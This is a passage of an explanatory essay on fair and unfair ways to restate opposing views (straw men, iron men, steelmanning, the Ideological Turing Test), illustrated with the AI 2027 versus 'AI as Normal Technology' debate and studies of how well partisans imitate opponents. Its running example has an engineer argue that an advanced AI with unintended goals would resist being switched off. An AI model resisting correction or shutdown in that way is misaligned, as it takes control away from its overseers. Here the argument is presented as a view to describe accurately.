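# Steelmanning opposing views on AI futures: how to read across perspectives and state the other side's position accurately

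## The dispute over AI's future and the ways of misstating a view

People who have spent years studying artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about what it will do to the world. Two long essays on the question appeared within about two weeks of each other in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) described a dated scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses humans at every task during 2027. In "AI as Normal Technology", published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its large economic effects to take decades. Both teams had access to the same language models and much the same test results.

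The two sides disagree about how capable AI will become, how fast it will improve, what will limit its effects, and whether the main danger comes from systems that escape human control or from people who use them for their own ends. The *AI 2027* team takes superintelligence seriously, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while Narayanan and Kapoor find the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it. The speed of improvement depends heavily on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI automates AI research and each generation helps to build a better one. On what limits AI's effects, Narayanan and Kapoor point to diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy as distinct from its invention. It will take a long time to learn who is right, because one side is talking about decades. Members of both teams met for two days in July 2025 to look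 for strong disagreements about the near term and, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, failed to find them. Even the arrival of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper) might not settle the dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI once it was built.

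Anyone who wants an opinion before then has to form it from arguments, and often from other people's summaries of them. Philosophers have named the main ways a summary can go wrong.

### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

A straw man is a misstated, weaker version of someone's position, which a critic attacks in place of the real one. In *The straw man fallacy*, the philosopher Douglas Walton starts from a three-part test by Johnson and Blair: the critic attributes position Q to someone, that person holds a different position, R, and the critic attacks Q as though the person held it. Walton then defines a person's position as the propositions she has committed herself to through what she has asserted and conceded in the discussion, regardless of what she privately thinks.

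Suppose Priya writes that AI could automate most routine programming by 2035 if companies make it reliable. Tom replies that Priya thinks programmers will be extinct in ten years, and calls this silly because firms still hire them. Tom has changed "could" to "will", extended the claim from routine programming to the whole profession, and dropped the condition about reliability. Walton observes that people often create straw men by dropping qualifications like these, and forecasts about AI contain many.

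The title *AI 2027* can lead readers into the same mistake. 2027 was the team's modal year, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of strong AGI. Their median years, by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. According to Asterisk, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. A critic who refutes a flat prediction of AGI in 2027 is therefore refuting a claim the team did not make.

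A critic can also mistake the kind of argument being made. Someone who argues from an analogy claims that two cases are alike in certain respects and that this gives some reason to expect a similar outcome. On Walton's account, treating the analogy as a proof, which any single difference would refute, is a variant of the straw man. Critics can make this mistake with the comparison of AI to electricity. The two differ in many ways, but a difference weakens the comparison only if it affects how quickly people and organisations can change what they do.

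A camp's position is harder to check than a person's because there is no single text to consult. Walton cites a trap that the logician Augustus De Morgan described in 1847, in which a critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then attributes the conclusion to all of them. Imagine that half of the people who worry about AI expect superintelligence within five years but think humanity would probably survive it. The other half think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone but expect it to be fifty years away. A critic who says that "the doomers" expect everyone to be dead in five years attributes to them a view that none of them holds.

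Walton treats a person's exact words, in context, as the final evidence of her position. If the author is present, she can say what she thinks now, though her earlier words still bind her. If she is absent, as is normal when someone reads an essay, Walton wants the reader to give her the benefit of the doubt between competing interpretations. The person most at risk from a misstatement is usually a bystander. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, quotes accounts on which a straw man works on a general audience, since a critic can hardly persuade the speaker that she meant something she did not mean. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that people can detect the misrepresentation only if they know the correct version. Readers who have met a view only through its opponents lack that knowledge, so they are badly placed to notice.

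A critic can quote opponents accurately and still misrepresent their position by treating a real but unusually poor argument for it as the best one. This fallacy is called the weak man. For example, a columnist might find a forum post whose writer fears AI because of a film about killer robots. She quotes it word for word, refutes it, and concludes that worry about AI comes from films. She misrepresents the wider worry by choosing that post to stand for it. Ribeiro's *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) recounts that Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished this form of the fallacy from the ordinary straw man in 2006. A critic can do the same with a single text. If an essay gives five independent reasons to expect slow adoption of AI, a critic can refute the weakest and leave the impression that the other four have been refuted too.

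A hollow man is an attack on a view that nobody holds. For example, a conference speaker says, without naming anyone, that some people think computers will stop improving next year, and then shows a rising graph to refute them. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), call phrases like "some say" the usual sign of a hollow man, because a speaker who names no one can't easily be accused of lying about anyone in particular. Many vague attributions refer to real views, though, so the phrase is only a reason to ask who holds the view and where they stated it.

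Aikin and Casey think it is sometimes acceptable to exaggerate, select or invent a bad argument. Teachers do all three, and a bad argument that many people accept may need to be refuted before a better discussion can start. In their view, it becomes wrong when the critic uses the bad argument in a way that ends the discussion too early and suggests that the people on the other side are not worth hearing. The columnist could have written fairly about the killer-robot film if she had said that better arguments exist and that she was not answering them.

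The last of the four, the iron man, is a version of a view that is better than the one its holder put forward. Suppose a company founder promises that her chatbot will cure every disease by next summer, and a doctor objects that clinical trials alone take years. An admirer replies that the founder obviously means that AI will speed up drug discovery over the coming decades. That claim is sensible, but the founder did not make it. The doctor answered what the founder said, yet now seems to be attacking a sensible claim. Aikin and Casey give a similar example from politics. The Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, which was false. A blogger defended him by saying that taxes fell on balance under Reagan, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty, which made a straw man of her claim.

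They also see good uses for steelmanning. It can help a hesitant student find the point she was reaching for, and an able opponent is worth having even if you have to invent her. They object when the improved argument is mistaken for the original, when time is wasted on a hopeless argument, or when people are rewarded for arguing badly.

### Terms for stating a view well

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can build, whether or not its holders have made it. The same text can be a steelman or an iron man, but anyone who presents the improved argument as the original speaker's own misrepresents that speaker. A faithful restatement instead summarizes a view in a way its holders would accept as what they believe and why, including any weak reasons they rely on.

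The Ideological Turing Test (ITT) checks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that its holders take the statement for one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a post for Econlib (2011), after the economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. The name adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan wanted to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then face libertarian readers in the same way. Caplan liked the test because nobody would have to take anyone's claims about their own ability on trust.

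A crux in a disagreement is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Two people in the same argument can have different cruxes. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, treats RSI as one. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned it in their essay, and explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect obstacles outside the AI system to limit its power however well it redesigns itself. Persuading them that RSI is near would therefore not be enough to lead them to Alexander's conclusion, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

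Differences of this sort are often part of a worldview, a set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. They find that the camps disagree about the present as well as the future. One widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and many people read it as proof of record-breaking adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They use "deployment" to mean giving people access to a capability, while "diffusion" also requires people to use it and change how they work. A reader who treats the two words as synonyms will misreport their view, even when quoting their figures correctly.

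Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. We can learn very little from one event, since a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. Measuring calibration also requires stated probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they see as the median outcome without giving a probability for it.

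### Three questions to ask of a source

A reader may want to know what an author believes, what the best case for it is, or whether it is true. Suppose an economist, Marta, writes that AI will add little to economic growth before 2030 because firms take years to reorganise.

Marta's beliefs are a matter of fact. Rob Bensinger makes this point in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), where he warns against giving credit for plausibility when the task is to report. The evidence is what she wrote and what she says when asked. A good answer keeps her "little" and her "before 2030", and gives her reason even if it is weak. Faithful restatement is the right method here, and a writer can test the result with the ITT or by showing Marta the summary.

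A steelman is the best case for Marta's view, so it can include reasons she never gave. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down anywhere an AI could learn it, and that the value of a task tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply. One commenter on Bensinger's post defends steelmanning on the ground that a philosopher replying to a paper mainly wants to know whether its conclusions are correct, so she needs to notice when a bad argument for them resembles a good one.

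Whether AI will add little to growth before 2030 is an empirical question. Growth figures and forecasts by well-calibrated people can help answer it. An adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design and carry out together to find out why they disagree or who is right, might also help. A strong steelman does not settle the question, because the opposite conclusion may have an equally strong one.

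People go wrong when they answer one of these questions with a method suited to another. A reader who builds the best case for slow growth and reports it as Marta's has made an iron man. A reader who finds Marta's own argument weak and concludes that growth is about to boom makes a different mistake, because the weakness of her argument is little evidence about growth. Caplan does see one link between understanding and truth. If people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, he takes that as some evidence against the position, though he calls the criterion imperfect and least reliable for highly idiosyncratic views.

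The first two questions are also related. A commenter on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack Davis's reply to Bensinger, asked whether one has to understand a view before steelmanning it. One has to understand Marta's argument to strengthen it, but one could find the best case for slow growth without ever having heard of her. Davis and Bensinger disagree about which of the two skills people should normally use, and the answer depends partly on which question a conversation is meant to address.

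A detailed scenario is hard to judge as simply true or false, because some parts can be right and others wrong. On the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people a definite hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 35%. The *AI 2027* team presented their scenario as one of many possible futures, so they would expect some details to be wrong. They made its claims concrete so that people could judge years later who had been right, which requires checking each claim separately.

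## Improving an opponent's argument or restating it as held

The disagreement between Rob Bensinger and Zack Davis rests on an older question about why anyone should study a view they reject. John Stuart Mill answered it in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He recommended both steelmanning and faithful restatement, so defenders of either can quote him.

### The case for repairing arguments

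Mill thinks that people who hold a true opinion but have never had to defend it hold it only as a prejudice, and that they tend to drop it at the first plausible objection. He considers the reply that students of geometry understand the theorems by learning the proofs, even if they have never heard anyone deny them. Mill answers that mathematics is unusual because all the argument is on one side. On any question where people can differ, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons. Even an astronomer has to show why the theory that the sun goes round the earth cannot be right. In morals, politics and the ordinary business of life, Mill reckons that three-quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals.

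Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Such a person's reasons may be good, and perhaps nobody has refuted them. But if he doesn't know the other side's reasons, he has no ground for choosing between the two sides, and Mill thinks he ought to suspend judgment. The dispute about AI fits this description fairly well. Both camps have seen much the same test results, so each has to explain why those results don't favour the other.

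Mill thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He regretted that schools in his day had no exercise for this. In medieval disputations, pupils had to defend their own opinion and refute the opposing one, though Mill complained that they took their premises from authority.

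Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, put the idea more sharply in 2008, before people called it steelmanning. He wrote that anyone who wants to be on the right side of a dispute will refute the other side's arguments, but "if you're interested in producing truth, you will fix your opponents' arguments for ...". After beating an argument, he added, one should also fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

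Davis quotes Kaas and supplies the reasoning. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do most accounting work by 2030, and a colleague objects that chatbots can't add up. If she just replies that they can, she learns nothing. If she looks for a better, related objection, she may notice that somebody has to sign the accounts and answer for them in court. If that objection exposes a weakness in her forecast, she can correct the forecast. Davis thinks a selfish wish to be right is enough to make people do this, without any appeal to politeness. He wants others to improve his objections before answering them, too. He points out that programmers accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own so routinely that they have no special word for it.

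The exercise is harder than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a law professor imitates a lawyer who claims to understand the strongest arguments against his position and concludes that he is right because they are all bad. The professor's remedy is an exam question on which students write up both sides of an argument and are graded on the worse one.

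### The case for restating arguments as held

Mill thought that to do justice to an adversary's arguments, students had to hear them from people who believed them and would "do their very utmost for them". Hearing them from their own teachers, in the teachers' wording and with refutations attached, was not enough. He turned to imaginary opponents only where real ones were missing. The main views of AI's future all have living defenders who publish, so Mill would presumably send a reader to them first.

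The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different reason, which concerned the critic's temptations. In a passage that the Colombo Telegraph reprinted, he wrote that critics enjoy hunting for hidden contradictions and become convinced that their opponent must be confused somewhere. They then read the opponent uncharitably, because this gives them an easy target. Refuting it amuses their supporters but usually has no bearing on the real issue. As an antidote Dennett recommended four rules, which he credited to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. They come from his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, which the blog kottke.org excerpted under the heading *Tools for thinking*. In order, they tell a critic to:

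1. State the other person's position so well that they reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, above all any that most people would dispute.
3. Mention anything learned from the other person.
4. Only then offer a word of rebuttal or criticism.

The opening rule asks for slightly more than a faithful restatement, since a person who gives that reply has heard her view put better than she put it herself. She decides whether the new wording still expresses her view, which keeps it from becoming an iron man. But a critic might also slip in a better reason, and she might adopt it on the spot. The summary would then match what she thinks now but misstate what she wrote.

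Bryan Caplan's essay *The Ideological Turing Test* turned restating an opponent's view from a matter of manners into something to measure. Paul Krugman had given two examples to support his claim about liberals and conservatives. He said that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics, which supports government spending to fight recessions, couldn't explain a Keynesian argument. He also said that conservatives, when asked what liberals want, offered theories such as that liberals like trains because trains make people more open to collectivism.

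Caplan accepted Krugman's standard but disputed his ranking. He wrote that nobody could earn an economics doctorate at Princeton without learning Keynesian arguments, but that it was easy to earn one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He offered to bet that he would fool more voters in the chat room than Krugman would. Following the economist Don Boudreaux, he said a fair match would compare intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, and he added that both contestants should come from the same field.

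A commenter on Econlib noticed that Caplan's post proposing the test quoted Krugman without his opening words, "In my experience with these things", which made the claim bolder. Walton warns about dropping qualifications in this way.

Other commenters found problems with the design. One suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool liberals far more easily than conservatives, so the choice of judges matters a great deal. Caplan's design uses judges from the side being imitated. Another thought that people arguing for something they don't believe would sound unconvinced. A third, an American Jew, expected minorities to do well because the majority's views surround them. He was sure he could pass for a Christian more easily than his Christian friends could pass for Jews. If he is right, a high score may partly reflect where someone has lived. Researchers have since measured how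 well people do on versions of the test.

One commenter's entire response was the word "Shibboleth", a password that identifies members of a group. A vote on who sounds like a believer can reward the right vocabulary. Someone could use all the favourite terms of people who fear AI without knowing why they fear it, while someone who explained those reasons perfectly in plain English might lose. Bensinger avoids this problem because the version of the test he cares about requires a person to describe someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly, but not to imitate their jargon or speech patterns.

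Bensinger argues that replacing someone's mistaken belief with a better one when describing their view makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's actions harder to understand. For example, a minister might delay an AI law because she thinks chatbots are a fad. A commentator who credits her with a subtle theory about the timing of regulation will be surprised when chatbots stay popular and she hurries the law through. Bensinger still finds steelmen useful for thinking of arguments one would otherwise miss, but he would organise most discussions around learning about the subject, passing each other's Ideological Turing Test (ITT) and looking for cruxes.

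### Steelmen that their targets disown

Some of the strongest complaints about steelmanning come from people whose arguments others have tried to improve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger quotes him and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said the same year that steelmanning usually produces something weaker than the original.

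Trying to strengthen an opponent's argument can weaken it. In *Against steelmanning*, the economics blogger Noah Smith explains that critics are unreliable guides to the best version of an idea because it hasn't persuaded them. He credits the point to a 2016 post of the same name by Ozy Brennan, who wrote as Ozymandias. Smith opposes mass deportation from the United States. If he tried to defend it honestly, he might say that it does little good but that law and order must come first, which its supporters would find feeble. Or he might say that it would make room for more legal immigration, which most of them don't want. He expects they would conclude that he was mocking them or hiding good arguments he could see.

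A writer could avoid this by arguing the case with more conviction than he has. Smith says this risks "sanewashing", which he considers dishonest. He declined a Washington Post editor's request for a series of articles steelmanning Donald Trump's economic proposals.

The same thing can easily happen with AI. Suppose an engineer, Ines, writes that companies will probably build superintelligence, and that training may give it goals its makers did not intend and cannot check. She argues that a system with such goals would have reasons to stop people from switching it off. She concludes that no company, however responsible, should build one until somebody can verify its goals. She adds that chimpanzees were worse off after humans became cleverer than them.

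Owen thinks machines with goals of their own belong in science fiction, but he wants to be fair to Ines, so he looks for the strongest reason to worry about advanced AI. He writes that advanced AI will help criminals and hostile governments attack computer networks and design pathogens, so companies should secure their most capable models and give access only to vetted customers. This argument may be correct, and Owen considers it a great improvement because it assumes nothing exotic.

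Ines would immediately reject Owen's version of her argument. Even a secured system frightens her, and vetting its customers does nothing about its goals. Owen has kept her conclusion that advanced AI is dangerous but changed the reason for it, and his new reason leads to a policy under which a responsible company could build the system she wants nobody to build.

If Owen had restated Ines's view instead, he might have written that she thinks developers cannot yet rely on training to produce the goals they intend, that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction whoever had built it, and that companies should wait until someone can check. He would also have included her comparison with humans and chimpanzees. Owen may believe none of this, and may find the comparison especially weak, but Ines would recognise the view as hers. The restatement also shows him what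 to dispute. He can ask what evidence there is about the goals that training produces, whereas evidence about criminals and pathogens would not affect her argument.

Yudkowsky allows for a case like Owen's. In a 2016 comment on Brennan's post, which Bensinger reproduces, he suggests telling the other person that you reject their reason for a claim but accept the claim because of a different argument, and asking whether that is enough to move on. They may say no, as Ines would have to, because their later conclusions depend on the original reason. Yudkowsky also approves of stating the nearby view that is most plausible on your own assumptions, since this at least shows the other person what those assumptions are.

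The LessWrong post *in favor of steelmanning* (2023) defends the practice by arguing that a steelman should seem strongest to the person building it, who is trying to improve their own picture of the world. In the post's example, a friend recommends a dog to someone who is feeling sad. The sad person doesn't much like dogs and is unpersuaded by the friend's main point, about how joyful they are. But the friend also mentions that the dog lies beside them and makes the house feel less empty, and the sad person decides to get a cat. A faithful restatement of the case for dogs would have missed that idea. The post compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone else's idea, and says that people who offer one should make clear that it is their own spin.

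Davis objects to Yudkowsky's advice that people who want to invent better arguments should leave the other person out of it. When Davis tries to improve his own code, he often fails, and a colleague with knowledge he lacks then spots the flaw. He sees no reason arguments should be different. He admits that some people who think they are steelmanning make the argument worse, and calls the ITT a crucial remedy for them. But he thinks anyone who needs the remedy in most conversations should find better people to talk to.

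These replies answer Karnofsky's complaint only in part. If Owen labels the misuse argument as his own, he misrepresents nobody, and he may even have learned something, as the person who bought the cat did. But he has learned nothing about loss of control, the subject Ines raised. Davis's case for repairing arguments depends on the repairer being able to tell a flawed claim from an unfamiliar one, and people from a different camp are likely to confuse the two. Owen removed the claim about goals because he thought it was the defect, but it was the point Ines was making.

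### When improving an argument is a fallacy

Scott Aikin and John Casey object that improving an opponent's argument can mislead readers about other people in the discussion. Suppose a third person, Lena, had already published a careful criticism of Ines's claim about goals, and Owen now writes in a newspaper that Ines is really worried about pathogens. Readers will think that Lena attacked a sensible concern about pathogens or failed to understand it. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the blogger who defended Eric Cantor did the same to Cantor's interviewer.

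Aikin and Casey's other objections, about wasted time and rewards for arguing badly, are much stronger in some cases than in others, as two of their imaginary students show. The philosopher John Rawls asks us to imagine people choosing principles of justice without knowing anything about themselves, and Alfredo objects that they couldn't. His professor turns this into a point about how social relations make people who they are. Alfredo probably didn't mean that, but he learns how to make a better objection. Bradley responds to Descartes' doubts about dreams and demons with a long story about cough syrup, beer and chickens. There may be some connection to Descartes, but the professor's search for it teaches the rest of the class nothing and shows Bradley that he doesn't need to do the reading.

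In a third example, closer to public debate, Sally says that people should ignore the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets soldiers' funerals and holds that God is punishing America for tolerating homosexuality. Priscilla replies that the church is really suggesting that a nation's fate depends on its moral fibre. Her reply gets the church a hearing for a view it didn't express. That view might be worth discussing, but it has little to do with the church's signs or Sally's objection to them.

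*Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) uses the same cases to mark the limits of open-mindedness. One difficulty with the objection about wasted time is that the critic has to judge when it applies. Someone who rejects a view will often think it is clearly beyond repair, and according to Brennan's argument, that person is the least able to tell. The objections about misleading an audience are easier to act on. A writer who attributes the improved argument to herself, and also answers the original, does not disguise what earlier critics were criticising.

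### What an ITT costs

Davis makes the most practical objection to the ITT, that it takes time. It tests how well a person understands someone else's picture of the world, and he would usually rather study the world. He says he couldn't pass as an advocate of Islam or extrasensory perception. He regards this as a real gap in his knowledge but thinks it's basically fine, because his time is limited and he already has strong reasons to reject the kind of mind such beliefs require.

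He also doesn't want to require critics to pass his ITT before they criticise him. Someone who only half understands his idea may still notice an error in it, and the requirement would keep that person quiet. He asks people to repeat his view in their own words only when they seem determined to misstate it. Either this puts the discussion back on track, or they refuse and he knows he can end it.

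In *On Liberty*, Mill answered a similar argument, that ordinary believers needn't know every objection to their creed so long as some expert could answer it. He granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that the experts, at least, must then know the objections "in their most puzzling form". By that standard, Davis can leave extrasensory perception alone, since he doesn't write about it for a living. But someone who advises a government on AI, or publishes criticism of other people's forecasts, is in the position of Mill's experts.

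The argument about effort also depends on knowing which views are hopeless. Two readers of Caplan's post argued about this on Econlib. One said that if somebody shows you a proof that one equals five, you needn't find the step where they divided by zero. The other replied that he had dismissed conservatism and libertarianism this way when he was a committed liberal, and had changed his mind only after he stopped. The arithmetic case is easy because, as Mill said of mathematics, there is nothing to be said on the wrong side. Most claims about AI's future are not like that. Yudkowsky advises people who give the other side any chance of having a good argument to try to pass its ITT.

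The critic does the work of restating an opponent's position, but often someone else benefits. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that writers in science and philosophy almost never follow the rule about restating the target's position, and accepts that in many cases it may not be worth the trouble. But he spends a lot of time forming quick first impressions of debates in fields outside his own, and critics who follow the rule save such readers a great deal of work. That is a good reason to hold published criticism to a higher standard than conversation. Bensinger's version of the test also takes less effort than Caplan's, because nobody has to keep up an impersonation for an hour.

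### The trouble with "charity"

People often call both methods "charity", a word Bensinger would like them to stop using. Some use it to mean trying to find out what a person thinks, others to mean steelmanning, and others to mean being friendly. His main objection is that it conflates a norm about kindness with a norm about holding accurate beliefs.

Even apart from kindness, "charitable" can mean several things. The law professor at The Volokh Conspiracy notes that a charitable reader might try to make a claim as true or as consistent as possible, fit it into a wider philosophy, or remove its uglier implications. Suppose a politician says that AI will never take anyone's job. The truest version would be that it won't take many jobs this year. If her earlier speeches all predicted that new jobs would replace the old ones, the most consistent version would be that AI won't reduce total employment.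 A friendly colleague might suggest that everyone forget she said it. According to a comment in *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, many people would consider "let's pretend you never said that" charitable, though it clearly doesn't interpret the words.

Charity can also help a critic dismiss an argument. The professor describes readers who come across a strange claim by a judge and charitably assume that it follows from the judge's political philosophy. They already reject the philosophy, so they can reject the claim without examining it. In the AI debate, a critic might similarly attribute a forecast to its author's enthusiasm for technology, or to her distaste for technology companies, and feel that this was charitable. Bensinger mentions another abuse, in which a person whose conclusion sounds absurd can call the critic uncharitable and, on social media, may never have to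 produce the better version of the argument.

In 2019 he wrote that the word's vagueness might be useful, because it lets people abandon a false view without embarrassment by saying they had meant the sensible one all along. He later decided the word was still not worth keeping. He proposes replacing it with several separate norms: stay civil, watch for one's own bias towards straw men, try to pass the other side's ITT, and use steelmen to widen one's thinking. To keep kindness and accuracy apart, he suggests looking for cases where they conflict, such as a friendly reading that makes the person's claim less plausible.

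The professor defends the older idea of interpretive charity, but holds that an interpreter must at some point be able to say that the author would never have thought of a given reading. With this limit, interpretive charity comes close to what Bensinger wants from an ITT, and the professor and Bensinger disagree more about terminology than about how to read.

### Which method for which purpose

One commenter who replied to Davis suggested steelmanning positions, not people, which settles much of the dispute. To persuade a particular person or negotiate with a group, the same commenter would use the ITT, because you have to start from what the other side believes. A campaigner who wanted Ines to support a law on pathogens would not persuade her by telling her that it met her concern.

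The sources disagree about steelmanning people who start from very different premises. The law professor recommends it for them and interpretive charity for intellectual peers, whereas Brennan's argument implies that critics make their worst steelmen when premises differ this much. The professor and Brennan have different aims. The professor wants the version the listener will find most compelling. Owen's misuse argument succeeds by that measure because it gives someone who dismisses talk of machine goals a reason to take AI risk seriously, but it doesn't accurately describe what Ines thinks or test whether she is right.

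The choice also depends on the setting. *In favor of steelmanning* advises staying close to the ITT during a conversation and leaving the steelman for afterwards, in private notes or with friends. Smith thinks Rapoport's rules can work well among people who all want the truth, and sometimes in a private attempt to change one person's mind. He is more doubtful about public argument, where the audience includes voters, officials and propagandists from both sides. Many of these people will first encounter the view in the critic's version. Restating the view as held is therefore more important in public than in private, and a public critic should add an improved version only if readers can tell whose it is.

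As the example of Marta showed, a steelman of a person's argument requires a faithful restatement first, while the best case for a conclusion may not. Davis would argue about the subject first and let his understanding of the other person improve as he goes, though he says it would alarm him if a debate with a believer left him no better at describing the belief. That order is risky for someone who wants to strengthen a particular person's argument, because they can't tell which parts the argument depends on until they can state it. If Owen had shown Ines a summary of her argument before he started improving it, his mistake would have come to light. Even *in favor of steelmanning*, whose writer admits to often stopping at the steelman because ITTs are harder, says that attempting the ITT can make the eventual steelman stronger.

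A commenter on that post asked why anyone should build a stronger version of an argument when they could look one up. When a view has no able defenders, someone has to build the argument, and Mill wanted a devil's advocate for that case. But the main views of AI's future have plenty of able defenders. Someone who finds a bad argument for one of these views in a newspaper will usually get a better one sooner by reading the view's best advocates than by inventing it, and can then improve on what they find.

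## Experiments on how well people describe views they reject

Psychologists tried something close to the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) about forty years before Bryan Caplan proposed it, and several teams have since run written versions. Their results differ, partly because they set different standards for passing.

### Reasons that the other side accepts

Brand, Brady and Stafford's 2025 paper shares its main title, *The Ideological Turing Test*, with Caplan's essay. The researchers recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of three disputes in Britain: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each participant imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for the opposing side. This produced 1,200 arguments on each topic.

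Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then rated the arguments without knowing who had written them. Each person rated their agreement with 60 arguments on a seven-point scale, and each argument was rated by ten people from each side. An imitation passed or failed according to the ratings it got from people who held the view.

The researchers used two criteria. Under the absolute criterion, an imitation passed if the rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree", the top two points on the scale. The relative criterion compared imitations with the real thing. The researchers averaged the ratings that genuine arguments received from their own side, rounded the average to the nearest point, and passed any imitation that reached it. Brand and colleagues report these pass rates:

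| Writers' own view | View they imitated | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Non-vegan | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | Vegan | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid vaccines | For Covid vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid vaccines | Against Covid vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Leave | Remain | 46% | 64% |
| Remain | Leave | 44% | 66% |

Differences between the raters explain why vegans' imitations did worst in the study on the absolute criterion and non-vegans' did best. Non-vegans gave other non-vegans' reasons for not being vegan an average rating of only 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation therefore passed the relative test if the rater was neutral about it. Vegans gave one another's arguments an average of 6.00, so anyone imitating a vegan needed at least "agree" on both criteria. The vegans' imitations averaged 4.46, almost the same as genuine non-vegan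 arguments, but they were unlikely to win strong agreement from raters who didn't agree strongly with their own side's arguments. Non-vegans even rated the case for veganism slightly higher (4.55) than their own side's case, perhaps because many people who eat meat have never thought of it as a position to defend.

Brand and colleagues leave open whether pass rates of 54% to 71% are surprisingly good or bad. The average ratings suggest that people knew their opponents' reasons fairly well, though not quite as well as the opponents did. Imitations scored below genuine arguments in all six groups, with gaps ranging from 0.03 of a point for vegans to 0.75 for opponents of vaccines.

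The researchers rewrote every argument in the first person and removed insults, which made passing easier. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." A pass therefore shows that a writer knew a reason, but it is weak evidence that he could state it fairly.

The raters also said how far they agreed with a reason, which is different from saying that it was their own. In the earlier example, Ines fears that companies will lose control of superintelligence, and Owen replaced her argument with one about criminals and pathogens. Ines might well agree that AI could help someone design a pathogen. Owen's argument would then pass, although it isn't why she wants companies to wait.

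People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, though the strength of this link depended heavily on which test was used. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. With the relative test, the figures were 58% and 56%. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed denied that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. The vaccine arguments came from an earlier study that didn't include these questions. The researchers can't tell whether generous people try harder to find good reasons for the other side or whether knowing those reasons makes people more generous.

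Brand and colleagues also expected people to do better if they often researched the topic or discussed it with people who disagreed, but found no evidence of this. On veganism, people who did more of either were less likely to pass the absolute test, but this may be the same artefact, since vegans probably discuss veganism more than others do. The researchers add that people may misreport how much they read, or may read mostly their own side. Someone who has followed the AI debate for years may therefore still not know what the other camp thinks.

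### Statements that readers take for genuine

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History in 2024, describes an experiment in which judges guessed who was pretending, as Caplan had wanted. Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols gathered the data in 2019. They asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to one of the two parties. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to pretend to belong to the other party. Writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, for a bonus of up to $4.

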